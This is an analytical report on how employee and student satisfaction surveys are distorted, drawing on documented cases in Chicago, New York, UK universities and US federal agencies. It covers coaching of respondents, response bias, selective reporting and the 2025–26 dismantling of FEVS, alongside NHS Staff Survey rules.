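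WTTW's report does not explain the district's finding. Reviewers may have read the email literally, as a request for strong answers in either direction. But a teacher with no strong view who learns that neutral answers hurt her school is unlikely to conclude that she should strongly disagree. Telling staff which answers to avoid is coaching in the usual sense of the word, whether or not it is a disciplinary offence.

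It is much less clear that the email caused the jump. The email went to teachers, but students from sixth grade up also take the survey. The results on support for students and on teaching, which probably depend heavily on students' answers, improved too. Elliot Ransom of UChicago Impact, the nonprofit that runs the survey with the district, told WTTW that big rises and falls do happen, for example when a school replaces its administration, and that one has to know the context. Coaching may have lifted some of South Loop's scores, but there is no way to tell how much.

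Ransom said that his organisation receives a handful of calls a year from school staff about how to run the survey, and refers possible ethical breaches to the district. The organisation had seen the South Loop email and passed on what it knew. After that, he said, the matter was entirely up to the district, which itself wanted South Loop to expand.

### New York City's school survey

In 2009, New York City's survey of parents, teachers and students counted for 10% of the letter grade the city gave each school. A high grade could exempt a school from its Quality Review, a form of inspection, for up to two years.

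The education news site Chalkbeat reported a blog post by a teacher, writing as Miss Brave, about how administrators at her school went through survey questions on which it had done badly and offered reasons to answer differently. Some teachers had said they were not in frequent contact with parents, and administrators suggested that the weekly homework sheet counted as contact. Others had complained about the narrow range of courses, and administrators replied that some third-grade classes were getting theatre. Miss Brave thought this absurd because the theatre course met once a week for about six weeks and reached very few classes. She wrote that she had answered truthfully, less out of integrity than because she was fed up with the school's efforts to satisfy the city's measures to the detriment of pupils.

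This is one teacher's account, without the administrators' side. But it is unusually informative, because it describes the coaching question by question and reports that it had no effect on at least one of the people coached. Managers who make their interest in the score too obvious may annoy staff into answering candidly.

In 2013, New York City's education department confirmed that it was investigating 21 cases of misconduct connected with that year's survey. In one case, a teacher accused the principal of Public School 58 in Queens of pressuring staff to rate the school favourably. The Washington Times (2013), summarising a New York Daily News story, reported that the survey could affect schools' letter grades, principals' bonuses and decisions on which schools to close. The department said that it took every report seriously and that the cases involved a negligible percentage of schools.

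The percentage was small, but it measures complaints rather than coaching. Teachers may be unwilling to report their own principal, especially one who coaches tactfully. Some of the 21 may also have been innocent. The Washington Times reported no outcomes, so all of these cases, including the one at Public School 58, remain allegations.

### Britain's National Student Survey

Some of the clearest documented coaching was aimed at students rather than staff. The UK's National Student Survey asks final-year students to rate their courses, and newspapers use the results in league tables. Like employees, students can be harmed by a bad result, which may devalue the degree they are about to receive.

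In 2008 a senior lecturer in psychology at Kingston University was recorded telling her students to inflate their ratings. She said that nobody would want to employ them if Kingston came bottom of the league tables, and that they were competing for jobs with graduates of other universities. "If you think something is a four (out of five), give it a five", she advised, because everybody else was doing the same. She called Kingston's poor marks for feedback "bizarre" and suggested that students had misunderstood the word. She said that feedback included any exchange in a seminar, and even her banging her head on the table if nobody answered her question.

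Newman (2008), in *Students urged to inflate national survey marks to improve job options*, reported the remarks. Several students had apparently complained about them to the vice-chancellor. Kingston University (2008) did not deny the remarks but called them inappropriate, regretted them "even if these remarks were not intended to be taken entirely literally", and described the episode as an isolated incident. It said it had already told staff to encourage honest answers and would now give them an agreed script. It also informed the public body that funded English universities. This is the only one of these cases in which the institution admitted that someone had done wrong.

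Other universities were more careful. Newman also reported that staff at London Metropolitan University's business school had instructions to show students a slide explaining that their answers would affect the university's reputation and their own award. At Anglia Ruskin University, which had just finished last in the Sunday Times league table, the vice-chancellor told all staff to make sure students understood how their ratings affected the perceived value of their degrees.

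In leaked emails reported in Varsity's *ARU makes desperate attempt to improve poll performance*, Anglia Ruskin's director of student affairs wrote that staff should not influence students "unduly", but that it was reasonable to point out to them that the university's reputation would attach to their degrees. He encouraged lecturers to end classes early and get students to "march off to a terminal straight away", and said colleagues would be looking for final-year students "to nobble". He told Varsity that he disapproved of crude attempts to get good marks and that the terminals were a convenience, since the survey company would otherwise pester students by phone. The students' union president supported the campaign.

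Most of that campaign encouraged students to take part, which is legitimate. The sentence about degrees is harder to classify. It doesn't recommend an answer and is probably true, but it gives students a reason other than quality to rate their course generously.

Documents later released under freedom of information laws revealed that the funding body had received complaints about eight universities. Wonkhe's *“Pressuring” students on NSS* summarised the Telegraph's report, in which students accused lecturers and heads of department of asking for high scores to raise the value of the students' degrees. Wonkhe, a higher education policy site, thought the small number of complaints suggested that most universities were using more appropriate means. That may be too generous, since a student who accepts the argument about her degree has every reason to avoid publicity that would undermine its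 value. Neither Newman nor Wonkhe reported what happened to the universities' scores.

### How managers do it

The cases involve several methods, which managers often combine.

| Method | Clearest example |
|---|---|
| Threat | CSB staff hear that Congress may abolish the agency if scores stay low |
| Appeal to shared interest | Students hear that low scores will devalue their degrees |
| Instruction on the scale | Teachers should avoid neutral answers; students should turn a four into a five |
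| Reinterpreting the question | A weekly homework sheet counts as contact with parents |
| Supervised completion | Lecturers send a class straight to survey terminals (a weak example) |

A threat and an appeal to shared interest differ mainly in how much people stand to lose. Nobody in these cases seems to have threatened to punish an individual for an unfavourable answer. Such a threat would be hard to carry out in a confidential survey, and a recording of it would end a manager's career. Managers are safer describing a danger to everyone, especially an outside one. At the CSB, where one person's answers could move the percent positive score by about three points, an employee who feared for her job also had a selfish reason to answer favourably.

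A single student's answer was unlikely to have much effect on Kingston's place in a league table. The lecturer's claim that everybody else was inflating their marks was therefore probably more persuasive than the talk of jobs, because it made lying seem like self-defence and honesty seem foolish. The advice was also self-defeating, because if students everywhere followed it, all the scores would be too high and the rankings would stay roughly the same.

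Reinterpreting the question is perhaps the hardest method to object to, because people forget things and a manager may be right to remind them. If a hospital has hired 20 more nurses, its managers can reasonably mention this before staff answer a question about staffing. One way to judge such reminders is to check whether they include anything that went badly. Miss Brave's administrators seem to have mentioned only what would raise the score.

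There is little evidence of managers supervising people as they complete surveys. Miss Brave joked that her administrators did everything except stand over teachers with a pencil, which implies that they did not do that. Varsity did not report that anyone at Anglia Ruskin watched students answer. Setting aside time and computers for a survey can be innocent, but it becomes a problem when a manager stays in the room.

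### What coaching can move depends on the scoring

The Kingston lecturer's advice may have been no help to Kingston, even if students followed it. Turning a four into a five does not change percent positive, so any benefit depended on how each newspaper calculated its table.

Suppose 100 staff answer one question. Twenty strongly agree, 40 agree, 20 are neutral, 10 disagree and 10 strongly disagree. On the NHS's 0 to 10 scale, the results would change as follows.

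| What staff do | Percent positive | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer honestly | 60 | 6.25 |
| Ten move from "agree" to "strongly agree" | 60 | 6.50 |
| Ten move from "disagree" to neutral | 60 | 6.50 |
| Ten move from neutral to "agree" | 70 | 6.50 |
| Ten move from "disagree" to "agree" | 70 | 6.75 |
| All choose an extreme, and neutral staff split evenly | 70 | 7.00 |

Moving neutral staff to "agree" is attractive to a manager because it raises both the mean score and the percent positive, and requires only a small lie from each person. Moving a critic from "disagree" to neutral raises the mean by the same amount but does not change the percent positive.

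The last row shows what would happen if staff followed the South Loop email exactly. Both scores rise, although the instruction is even-handed, because more people in this group agree than disagree. In an unhappy group, the two scores can move in opposite directions. If the proportions are reversed, 20 staff strongly disagree, 40 disagree, 20 are neutral, 10 agree and 10 strongly agree. When everyone then chooses an extreme, the mean falls from 3.75 to 3.00, but percent positive rises from 20 to 30. A neutral answer counts the same as a negative one in percent positive, so that score can only rise when neutral staff have to take sides. Under that rule, the principal's claim that neutral answers hurt the school would be correct.

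FEVS reports the percentage of positive answers, so the CSB's score could not have risen because staff who were already positive answered more emphatically. The 2017 rise required existing staff to switch to positive answers or new staff to give them. On the four satisfaction questions, the average share of negative answers fell by 15 points between 2016 and 2017, and the share of neutral answers by only 7, so the rise did not come mainly from undecided staff. If the staff meeting produced this change, it must have led several critics to give favourable answers. People who fear for their jobs might do that, but so might people whose workplace has improved.

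### The NHS

None of these cases comes from the NHS, but that does not show that coaching is rare there. The Kingston and South Loop cases are well documented only because of a tape and a leaked email. NHS managers could use most of the same methods in a ward meeting and leave no record. A chief executive could also truthfully tell staff that their answers help decide the trust's place in the league table, a milder version of what the CSB's staff heard.

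It would take little coaching to raise a trust's engagement score. If 4% of respondents answered just one step more positively on every engagement question, the score would rise by 0.1, enough to cancel a fall like the national one in 2025.

NHS England's 2025/26 specification is unclear about whether mean scores or the percentage of positive answers decide a trust's rank. A manager trying to raise that rank would therefore do best to focus on staff who give neutral answers, because moving them to "agree" raises both measures.

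## Choosing who answers and when

Coaching raises scores only if somebody gives an answer she would not otherwise have given. A manager can also raise scores by changing the mix of people who reply, which doesn't require anyone to lie. This is much harder to object to, since asking staff to fill in a survey is normally a good thing to do.

### How a score rises when no answer changes

*Non-response bias* is the error that arises when the people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who don't:

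**non-response bias = (1 − r) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)**

Here r is the response rate as a fraction. If everybody replies, 1 − r is zero and there is no bias. There is also no bias if respondents and non-respondents hold the same views, even when the response rate is very low.

Take the earlier example of a trust with 600 content staff and 400 discontented ones, where the correct score is 60.

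| What happens | Content staff who reply | Discontented staff who reply | Response rate | Percent positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody chases replies | 240 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 40% | 60 |
| Chasing reaches only content staff | 360 of 600 | 160 of 400 | 52% | 69 |
| Chasing reaches everyone equally | 360 of 600 | 240 of 400 | 60% | 60 |
| Something puts off discontented staff | 240 of 600 | 107 of 400 | 35% | 69 |

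When chasing reaches only content staff, the 480 people who still don't reply are split evenly between content and discontented. The bias is 0.48 × (69.2 − 50), or 9.2 points. The response rate rises by 12 points, but the score becomes much less accurate. Discouraging discontented staff from replying produces the same wrong score, but a response rate of 35% would prompt awkward questions, whereas a rise to 52% might earn the manager praise.

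Nobody can calculate the bias directly, because the mean score of non-respondents is unknown. At the NHS's 49% response rate in 2025, a 10-point gap between respondents and non-respondents would bias the result by about 5 points.

Managers usually know which departments are content but not which individuals, and this limits what they can achieve by targeting. Suppose a trust has two departments of 500 people, one 70% content and the other 50%. If managers raise the response rate from 40% to 60% in the happier department only, the trust's score rises from 60 to 62. That is still useful to a trust near a threshold. The Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, noted in *Battling against the odds* that national results had typically moved by only one or two points a year.

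A bigger distortion requires an appeal to complete the survey that works better on contented staff than on discontented staff in every department. A letter from the chief executive could plausibly do this, because staff who like her are more inclined to do what she asks.

### What the NHS rules fix

The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *2026 NHS Staff Survey Guidance for Participating Organisations* sets out common rules that trusts have to follow on most of this.

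| Lever | What the 2026 rules fix | What a trust still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Nearly everyone the trust directly employs on 1 September gets an invitation | The staff list, and which jobs move to other employers |
| Reminders | The contractor sends six emails, or two letters, to people who have not replied | Its own messages and visits, which it can aim at chosen departments |
| Prizes | The contractor runs any draw | Whether to hold one, what to offer, and rewards for whole teams |
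| Paid time | Trusts that invite staff by email must let them answer at work | Which staff it can spare |
| Briefings | Standard wording for invitations | An added paragraph, a chief executive's letter and guides for managers |
| Dates | At least eight weeks, closing on 27 November | An earlier start, and the timing of its own announcements |

As recently as 2020, trusts could survey either all staff or a sample, according to NHS England's *2020 National NHS Staff Survey* (2021). They must now invite all eligible staff, so they can no longer pick a convenient sample.

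### Who counts as staff

Each trust draws up its own list. The contractor checks it, and the Coordination Centre then checks an anonymised copy. The centre admits in its *2026 NHS Staff Survey Sampling Handbook* that it cannot find every error this way. If someone finds an error after the survey has started, the centre may leave the trust's results out of its published reports.

Leaving known critics off the list would be crude, and in a large trust it would barely change the score. If 60% of 5,000 respondents were positive, omitting 50 critics would raise the score from 60 to only 60.6. Those 50 people would also wonder why they hadn't received a questionnaire. In a unit of 38 respondents, however, omitting just two critics would raise a score of 60 by more than three points.

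Legitimate exclusions can matter more. The survey does not cover agency locums, outside contractors' employees or people who work for companies the trust itself owns. If a trust moves its cleaners and porters into such a company, its national results no longer include their views. Its score may improve as a result, though a trust is very unlikely to reorganise its workforce for the sake of a survey. Lewis and Latimore (2017) explain in *Are Response Rates to Organizational Climate Surveys Influenced by Informing Respondents* that FEVS has gaps too, leaving out political appointees, seasonal workers and recent recruits.

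The survey also misses people who have resigned. In the trust with 1,000 staff, suppose 80 of the 400 discontented employees leave in August and their replacements start in October. Neither group can take part. The remaining staff are 65% content, so the score rises by five points even if everyone replies. High turnover can therefore raise a bad employer's score for a while, though the new recruits may be just as unhappy by the following autumn.

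The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *Guidance for Contractors 2026* has mostly sensible rules for people who leave during the survey. Someone who leaves before the first invitation goes out drops out of the response-rate calculation. Anyone who leaves later still counts as a non-respondent and can still use the online link, but the contractor stops sending them reminders. Suspended staff remain eligible, which matters if a trust has suspended somebody for raising concerns.

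The rule for removing ineligible staff looks easier to abuse. Until 20 November, trusts can tell the contractor that people on the list were never eligible, and the code for ineligibility overrides every other code, including the one for a completed questionnaire. A trust could in theory remove a known critic after she had replied. It would have to report her falsely as ineligible, without knowing whether or how she had answered, and there is no sign that any trust has done this.

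### Reminders, prizes and paid time

The contractor sends the official reminders to everyone who hasn't replied, so trusts can't use them to chase selected staff. But trusts can see how many people have answered. Picker offers its clients a dashboard of response rates, and its *Ways to improve NHS Staff Survey response rates* advises them to target departments where response is low and encourage "healthy competition" between areas. A trust that wanted a better score could instead concentrate on its happier departments. It would know roughly which those were from last year's results and from a separate quarterly survey that asks the same nine engagement questions.

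In *Thank You to the 36% of Staff Who Have Already Completed* (2025), Wirral University Teaching Hospital (WUTH), a trust near Liverpool, assured employees that it could see how many of them had replied but not who. It also urged every area to reach ten responses, the threshold for reporting results. A manager who expects bad results may prefer to stay below ten. At a 49% response rate, a team of 18 would probably fall short even if the manager did nothing.

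The Wirral trust also held a prize draw, with prizes including an iPad, an extra day's leave and a year's free parking, according to WUTH's *NHS Staff Survey* (2025). With one day left, 40.96% of staff had replied. Mersey Care (2025), a nearby mental health and community trust, offered £50 shopping vouchers in an "early bird" draw for people who replied by 31 October.

These prizes don't depend on anyone's answers. They may attract people with no strong feelings about their employer, but they could put off people who are afraid. The Coordination Centre warns that a draw can make staff suspect that their employer has access to the survey data. To get the prizes to the winners, the contractor also has to give the employer their contact details, which reveals that they took part, though not what they said. If frightened staff are also the most critical, a draw could raise both the response rate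 and the score.

The centre suggests rewarding whole teams as a more inclusive alternative. Mersey Care (2025) gave tea and coffee hampers to four teams in November. But team rewards bring a different kind of response pressure. In a team of 12, a nurse who would rather not take part may have to explain to colleagues why the team missed out on a reward.

Paid time to complete the survey is the least objectionable incentive. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre's *NHS Staff Survey FAQ* (2025) strongly recommends it, citing research that it can boost response. But an office worker can easily find 20 minutes, while a nurse on an understaffed ward may not, even when the policy allows it, and she probably has more to complain about. Weighting by occupation would not make up for replies missing from the worst wards.

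### When a briefing becomes coaching

Managers usually hear about the survey before their teams do. Mersey Care gives its managers a guide, key messages and leaflets on incentives, confidentiality and common myths. Material like this can stop managers from improvising, which is useful given what some managers said in Chicago and Kingston.

Still, it is hard to encourage participation without mentioning what has gone well. Trusts may add a few lines to the official invitation about how they have used earlier results, and the Coordination Centre urges them to publicise the action they have taken. This is sensible, because staff who think nobody acts on the survey won't bother with it. But an employee may then read a short list of her employer's achievements just before she starts answering.

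AFGE Local 1812's *Someone, Anyone, Please Fill It Out* shows how staff may react. The union described a memo that managers at the US government agency behind Voice of America gave supervisors during FEVS, when only 20% of employees had replied so far, compared with 40% the year before. In the memo, managers asked supervisors to encourage participation and listed improvements, including an ombudsman they called an employee advocate. The union objected that an ombudsman has to be neutral. The union's account is hostile, and the memo as quoted contained no instructions on how to answer. But the list of improvements presented the agency favourably, much as the Chemical Safety Board's defence of its record did, and it reached staff while they could still fill in the survey.

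### Choosing the date

A trust cannot delay the NHS survey until a scandal has died down, because the closing date is fixed. Trusts may start before the latest permitted date of 5 October, and the Coordination Centre encourages them to, but they cannot move the survey to spring. They can still delay bad news. A trust planning redundancies or higher parking charges could announce them on 30 November rather than 1 November, and nobody could easily prove that the survey was the reason.

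Pay probably has the clearest effect on answers. The Nuffield Trust reported that satisfaction with pay fell by 6% in 2017, the only result that year to change by 5% or more. It rose steeply between 2022 and 2023, by which time most NHS staff had received a pay deal after a winter of strikes. The share who would recommend their organisation as a place to work also rose, from 57.4% to 61.1%, according to the national briefing on the NHS Staff Survey (2026). The deal can't explain all of the improvement, since much else changed that year, but an employer might still get higher scores by holding a survey just after a pay rise.

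NHS trusts have little scope to do this, because the government largely decides what their staff are paid and when. A private company that sets its own pay, bonuses and survey dates would have far more.

Outside events can affect survey answers even when nobody is trying to manipulate them. NHS England warned readers that staff answered the 2020 survey between two waves of Covid. In the United States, the Partnership for Public Service hoped to launch its replacement for the cancelled 2025 FEVS in mid-October, but a government shutdown delayed it. The survey opened on 10 November, during the shutdown, according to the Partnership's *Answering your questions about our new Public Service Viewpoint Survey*. The organisers wanted opinions about the whole year, which are hard to give while going unpaid.

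*Does "When" Matter?* (Hess and Lewis, 2015) analysed 392,752 responses to the 2014 FEVS and found little connection between scores and the time of day or day of the week.

### Do later replies raise scores?

How long a survey stays open may matter more. In *Does the length of the fielding period matter?*, Sigman, Lewis and colleagues (2015) examined what would have happened if the 2011 FEVS had closed after two weeks instead of the usual six or so. In 30 large agencies, 41% of replies arrived after the first two weeks. Without them, the overall satisfaction score would have been 1.3 points lower and the engagement score 1.4 points lower, even after weighting. The effect varied widely between agencies. Satisfaction would have dropped by 5.9 points at one and risen slightly at another.

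The calculation has the same form as the non-response formula, with late respondents in place of non-respondents. A 1.3-point difference when 41% reply late implies that late respondents were about three points more positive than early ones. People who planned to leave their agency were slightly more likely to reply early.

Hess and Lewis found a similar pattern in 2014. On a five-point scale, the average score rose from 3.48 among people who replied in the first week to 3.61 among those who replied in the sixth. They judged the differences between weeks too small to matter in practice. That is reasonable for describing the federal workforce, but less so for a ranking. The average over all six weeks was about 0.06 higher than in the first week alone. On the NHS's 0 to 10 scale, this would be about 0.15, more than the fall in engagement across the NHS in 2025.

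This pattern doesn't hold in every staff survey. *Early versus Later Respondents in Intranet-based, Organizational Surveys* (Borg and Tuten, 2003) examined two international company surveys and found no relationship between when people replied and how satisfied they were with their jobs.

Late respondents are also a poor guide to people who never reply. The union at Voice of America's parent agency said that more employees than usual were refusing to take part because "nothing changes". If angry staff reply at once and those who have given up never reply, the late respondents could be happier than either group.

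### Do response drives raise scores?

The evidence on response drives is much thinner. In 2024 the US Social Security Administration ran a contest between its components, with trophies for the highest and most improved response rates. Some employees took part in ice bucket challenges or shaved "FEVS" into their hair. The agency's response rate and all its index scores rose, according to Federal News Network's *4 agencies’ approaches to reach higher FEVS response rates*. But without a similar agency that held no contest for comparison, we can't tell whether the drive got happier employees to respond, made employees happier or didn't affect the scores.

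The Department of Energy also increased its response rate that year, to 78%, the highest of any large agency. Its engagement score was 80%, against 73% across the government. This is weak evidence of a connection between the two, because Federal News Network reported that Energy's score had risen by only one point since 2023 and had already been 77% in 2020.

In NHS England's survey of its own employees, by contrast, response increased by 8% in 2025, to 66.1%, but results got worse on 80 questions and better on only 37, according to NHS England's *2025 NHSE Staff Survey Summary Report* (2026). The government had announced that spring that it would abolish the organisation, which gave staff good reason to be unhappy. A response drive evidently doesn't guarantee better scores, though these might have been even worse without one.

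The national NHS figures also offer little support for the idea that more replies mean higher scores. The number of respondents rose by about 11% in 2023 and another 9% in 2024. The share who would recommend their organisation rose by nearly four points in 2023 and fell slightly in 2024. National totals could easily hide a drive for more replies that inflated one trust's score, so comparing trusts, or sending extra reminders to randomly chosen staff, would be a better test.

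### Why employers should still chase replies

When few staff respond to a survey, the true figure for all staff could be far from the reported one. About a third of eligible federal employees answered FEVS in 2022, and 31% of respondents were not satisfied with their organisation. The true figure was about 10% if every non-respondent was satisfied, and about 77% if none was. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the response rate alone can't rule them out. If 80% of staff had answered, the range would have been only 20 points wide. US federal guidelines call for an analysis of non-response bias when a survey's expected response rate is below 80%. OPM (2024) reported a rate of 41% for the 2024 FEVS, up from 39%.

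Some groups also need more time or encouragement than others. In all 30 agencies that Sigman and colleagues studied, members of ethnic minorities were more likely to reply late. The NHS Staff Survey Coordination Centre says it sets an eight-week minimum because shorter survey periods particularly reduce response from ethnic minority staff. A trust that stopped promoting the survey after two weeks might hear from too few of these staff, and the racism measure in its oversight score depends entirely on their answers.

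The Coordination Centre warns trusts not to present a high response rate as a "good result", or to spend money just to raise it. Picker, which runs the centre and also sells services to trusts, calls 49% "a good benchmark figure for trusts to aim for". The two pieces of advice do not quite contradict each other, but busy managers will probably remember the 49% figure better than the warning.

Some of the most useful work is routine, such as correcting staff contact details. The NHS email system deactivates accounts that nobody has used for 30 days, so a porter who never logs in may not receive any invitations. The centre still counts him as a non-respondent, which gives the trust a reason to find an address that works. Correcting his address gives him a chance to answer, and nobody has to know or guess what he will say.

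## Changing, filtering or cancelling the survey

A manager who coaches staff has to persuade them, meeting by meeting, to change their answers. Whoever controls the survey can leave the answers alone and instead change what a question means, choose which results people see, or decide not to hold it. There have been disputes about all three in the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS).

### Redefining "senior leaders"

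Several FEVS questions were about "senior leaders", such as whether they were honest. For years the survey's definition of the term was "the heads of departments/agencies and their immediate leadership team", who could be political appointees or career officials. In 2018 OPM introduced a different definition, "the nearest senior executive" in the employee's "organizational structure", such as a member of the Senior Executive Service (the top tier of federal managers), a director or a high-grade civil servant. A park ranger who had been rating the interior secretary's team might now be rating a regional director.

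PEER's *Lawsuit on Why Employee Rating of Trump Appointees Ended* (2018) argued that the change left almost the whole workforce unable to rate political leaders. PEER said it was trying "to verify reports" that the White House had ordered the change to stop staff from criticising the administration. OPM's director at the time, Jeff Pon, had given a different explanation that April, telling departments that the year's improvements included clearer definitions recommended by "agency stakeholders", whom he did not name. PEER asked for the relevant emails, got no answer and sued. It is unclear what records the lawsuit produced, if any, so the White House's involvement remains an allegation.

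PEER may also have overstated the change. According to Government Executive's *Advocacy Group Sues for Documents on Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Tweak* (2018), the new definition appeared in a test version of the 2018 survey. If OPM used it only there, everyone who received the ordinary version rated the same people as before.

OPM had a legitimate reason to revise the wording. Years earlier, the Senior Executives Association had complained in *Setting the Record Straight on the Term "Senior Leaders" in the FEVS* that staff could not tell whether "senior leaders" meant political appointees, career executives or anyone else who seemed senior. The association had its own interest, because journalists were blaming its members for poor morale. But the Partnership for Public Service, which strongly opposes OPM's recent changes to the survey, concedes that the term lacked a consistent definition.

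A change like this can alter a score substantially. In a 2025 survey, the Partnership for Public Service asked about political and career leaders separately. Its *Federal Public Service in Peril* reports that 8.9% of staff at the Department of Homeland Security agreed that political leaders generated high levels of motivation, and 20.3% agreed that career leaders did. Asking about career leaders instead of political leaders would have more than doubled the percent positive without anyone changing their mind. A definition in small print would probably have less effect, because many people don't read it and because 2025 was an unusually bad year for political leaders.

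### Leaving out the neutral answers

An agency can also report results selectively without changing the survey. In 2023 FedSmith, a website for federal employees, published a complaint from a recently retired agency employee. OPM's report on the 2022 survey listed the questions with the lowest percent positive, but the retiree's agency gave its staff a list of the questions with the highest percent negative, which left out the neutral answers.

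One question asked whether staff believed that their agency would use the results to make it a better place to work. Across the government, 43% did not answer positively. The agency's own report showed only that 13.5% had answered negatively. This comparison is a little unfair to the agency, because it mixes two groups of people as well as two measures. But the writer also gives the missing neutral share as 21.9%. If that figure is for the agency, the same answers could produce any of these results:

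| Way of presenting the agency's answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Percent positive | 64.6 |
| Percent not positive | 35.4 |
| Percent negative, with neutral answers left out | 13.5 |
| Percent positive among staff who took a side | 82.7 |

The agency did somewhat better than the government as a whole, but its report made the problem look less than half as big as it was. (The last row is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that the agency went that far.) The understatement is greater when more people give neutral answers. In the Homeland Security inspector general's San Diego office, 35% answered negatively about reprisal and only 20% said they felt safe from it. A reader who saw only the first figure might assume that most staff felt safe.

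Percent negative is a reasonable measure, and it may be better than percent positive for finding where staff are angry rather than undecided. It becomes a problem when an organisation chooses the measure after seeing the results, or hides the others. The retired employee believed that many agencies did the same, but offered only one report as evidence and doubted that anyone had meant to mislead. OPM published governmentwide figures in full, so a suspicious reader could check the agency's version against them.

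### The missing year

OPM delayed the 2025 survey, then cancelled it that August, making 2025 the first year without one in more than two decades. Officials had mentioned more urgent work and revising the questions. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, later called the decision a postponement.

Each agency's duty to survey its staff annually dates from 2004, and in 2025 regulations prescribed 16 questions. The law does not oblige OPM to run a survey for the agencies. Friedman (2025) reported in *Amid Data Gap, an Alternative to FEVS Emerges for Federal Employees* that agencies could still run their own surveys if they consulted OPM first, but that most did not appear to be planning to. An agency that ran no survey seems to have ignored the law, but it faced no clear penalty.

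The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) needed OPM much less, because it had run its own All-Employee Survey every year since 2006. Nearly three-quarters of its staff usually took part. In 2024 about 72% said they were satisfied with their jobs, up from about 55% a decade before. *VA cancels plans for employee satisfaction survey this year* (2025) reported that the department dropped the survey days after OPM's announcement. Its press secretary said that it was "following OPM's lead" and that employees were happy with the improvements it was making. The department had cut nearly 30,000 jobs since January and was ending its contracts with most of its unions. The press secretary may have been right about the employees, but without the survey the department had lost its best way to check.

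Nobody has shown that either body cancelled its survey to avoid a bad result, but a cancellation has the same effect on the record whatever the motive. Suppose an agency's true scores are 65 in 2024, 40 in 2025 and 50 in 2026. Without the 2025 score, Congress would see a 15-point fall over two years but miss the 25-point drop and partial recovery. If the questions also changed in 2026, it might not see even the 15-point fall.

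### A replacement with different respondents

The Partnership for Public Service, which no longer had the data for its Best Places to Work ranking, ran its own survey from 10 November to 19 December 2025. The government scored 32.0 out of 100 on the survey's engagement and satisfaction index. The index covers similar topics to earlier ones, but the Partnership warns that the scores are not directly comparable.

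| | FEVS | Partnership's 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | OPM | A nonprofit critical of the administration |
| How staff heard of it | Invitations from OPM, based on staff lists | Unions and employee organisations, through personal email |
| Respondents | 624,800 (2020) | 11,083 |
| Response rate | About 44% (2020) | Unknown, as there was no staff list |
| Core questions | 90 (2024) | 23 |

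Self-selection is a bigger problem than the small number of respondents. In a random sample of 11,083 people, chance would typically shift a result by less than one percentage point. But these respondents had a link to a union or employee organisation, or heard about the survey some other way, and chose to take part during a bitter conflict between those unions and the government. If discontented staff were twice as likely to respond as contented staff, a workforce split evenly between the two would score about 33. If they were three times as likely, a workforce that was 60% content would get the same score. The Partnership weighted its data much as OPM had done in 2024, but that would not correct for discontented staff being more likely to respond within each department.

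The sponsor matters too. When the Partnership for Public Service released the results, its chief executive, Max Stier, called the administration's management "malpractice". Employees who agreed with him had more reason to respond. But some employees may have been more honest in an outside survey that reached them through their union than they would have been with OPM. If so, part of the gap reflects candour rather than bias.

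The survey is still decent evidence that things got worse, especially in certain places, though it is a poor measure of how many points the government lost. The Department of Health and Human Services had been among the top five large agencies since 2016, but in 2025 it scored 20.4, one of the lowest results. If angry employees were overrepresented across the government, every agency's score would fall, but the department would not necessarily drop so far in the ranking. A real collapse in morale is more plausible because the department had been through heavy cuts.

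The Partnership is running the survey again in autumn 2026, and unions are again urging members to take part, as in IFPTE's *Federal Sector Members* (2026). Comparing the survey's two rounds should be safer than comparing either with FEVS, if the unions reach a similar mix of people each time.

### The end of FEVS

In May 2026 Kupor said that OPM would revive the survey in a slimmer form. But OPM proposed new regulations on 2 July, and a week later Kupor told agencies in *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* (2026) that OPM would no longer run FEVS and that they must survey their own staff. The final rule appeared on 29 October and took effect on 30 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). Agencies had until the end of the year to hold their surveys, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Federal employee viewpoint survey ends as OPM tells agencies to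 run their own* (2026), which drew on a summary by an association of federal employees and retirees.

The number of required questions fell from 16 to 10. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks to decentralize, revise governmentwide federal employee survey* (2026) listed the changes in the July proposal:

| Change | Subjects of the questions |
|---|---|
| Kept (4) | Cooperation between colleagues; recognising differences in performance; how one's work relates to the agency's goals; reporting violations without fear of reprisal |
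| Reworded (1) | Whether managers "clearly" communicate goals ("clearly" is new) |
| Added (5) | Supervisor's feedback; supervisor holding the team accountable; feeling empowered; dealing with poor performers; what usually happens to poor performers |
| Dropped (11) | Satisfaction with job, organisation, recognition, information and involvement in decisions; recommending the organisation; workload; chances to improve skills; use of talents; skills in the work unit; whether the agency will use the results |

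The association's summary of the final rule covers most of the same topics but also mentions chances for advancement, so some of the final wording may differ.

The dropped questions include all three used in the Partnership's index (willingness to recommend the organisation, satisfaction with it and job satisfaction). Their removal was almost certainly deliberate. In OPM's *Measure What Matters*, Kupor complained that the survey had come to be used for "vanity metrics" such as Best Places to Work. He argued that it was expensive, was run too rarely and gave managers little they could act on. In its formal comments, the Partnership for Public Service (2026) accused OPM of trying to avoid accountability for the previous year and a half.

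The list contains evidence for both sides. An administration that wanted only flattering results would probably have dropped the question about reprisal, on which just 22.5% of staff had been confident in the Partnership's survey. Adding "clearly" makes a statement harder to agree with, so it may lower scores. The questions about poor performers were old ones that OPM had removed under the Biden administration. But FEDmanager's *OPM Ends FEVS, Highlights Strong Accountability in Quarterly Survey* (2026) shows that OPM has continued to ask its own staff whether they would recommend it as a place to work, so it evidently finds the answer useful.

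The change in who runs the survey may matter more than the changes to the questions. Under OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026), each agency decides who is eligible, whether to invite everyone or a sample, when to hold the survey and how to weight the answers. The NHS rules take most of these choices away from trusts. An agency can add questions, including the dropped ones, but needs separate approval, which the Partnership expects could take months. The playbook suggests a definition of "senior leaders" that again begins with the heads of agencies, although none of the ten required questions mentions senior leaders.

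Agencies must send every respondent's answers to the required questions, without names, to OPM and the White House budget office, but they may publish much less. The playbook advises them to report the shares of positive, neutral and negative answers, but lets each agency decide "the manner and content" of what it publishes, or publish nothing if disclosure would harm national security. The Partnership for Public Service's *OPM Dismantles Centralized Federal Employee Survey, Abandoning Workplace Accountability and Transparency* (2026) notes that agencies need not publish their response rates or methods. It also raises the concern that leaders will have easier access to individual answers, which could frighten staff into not responding or answering favorably.

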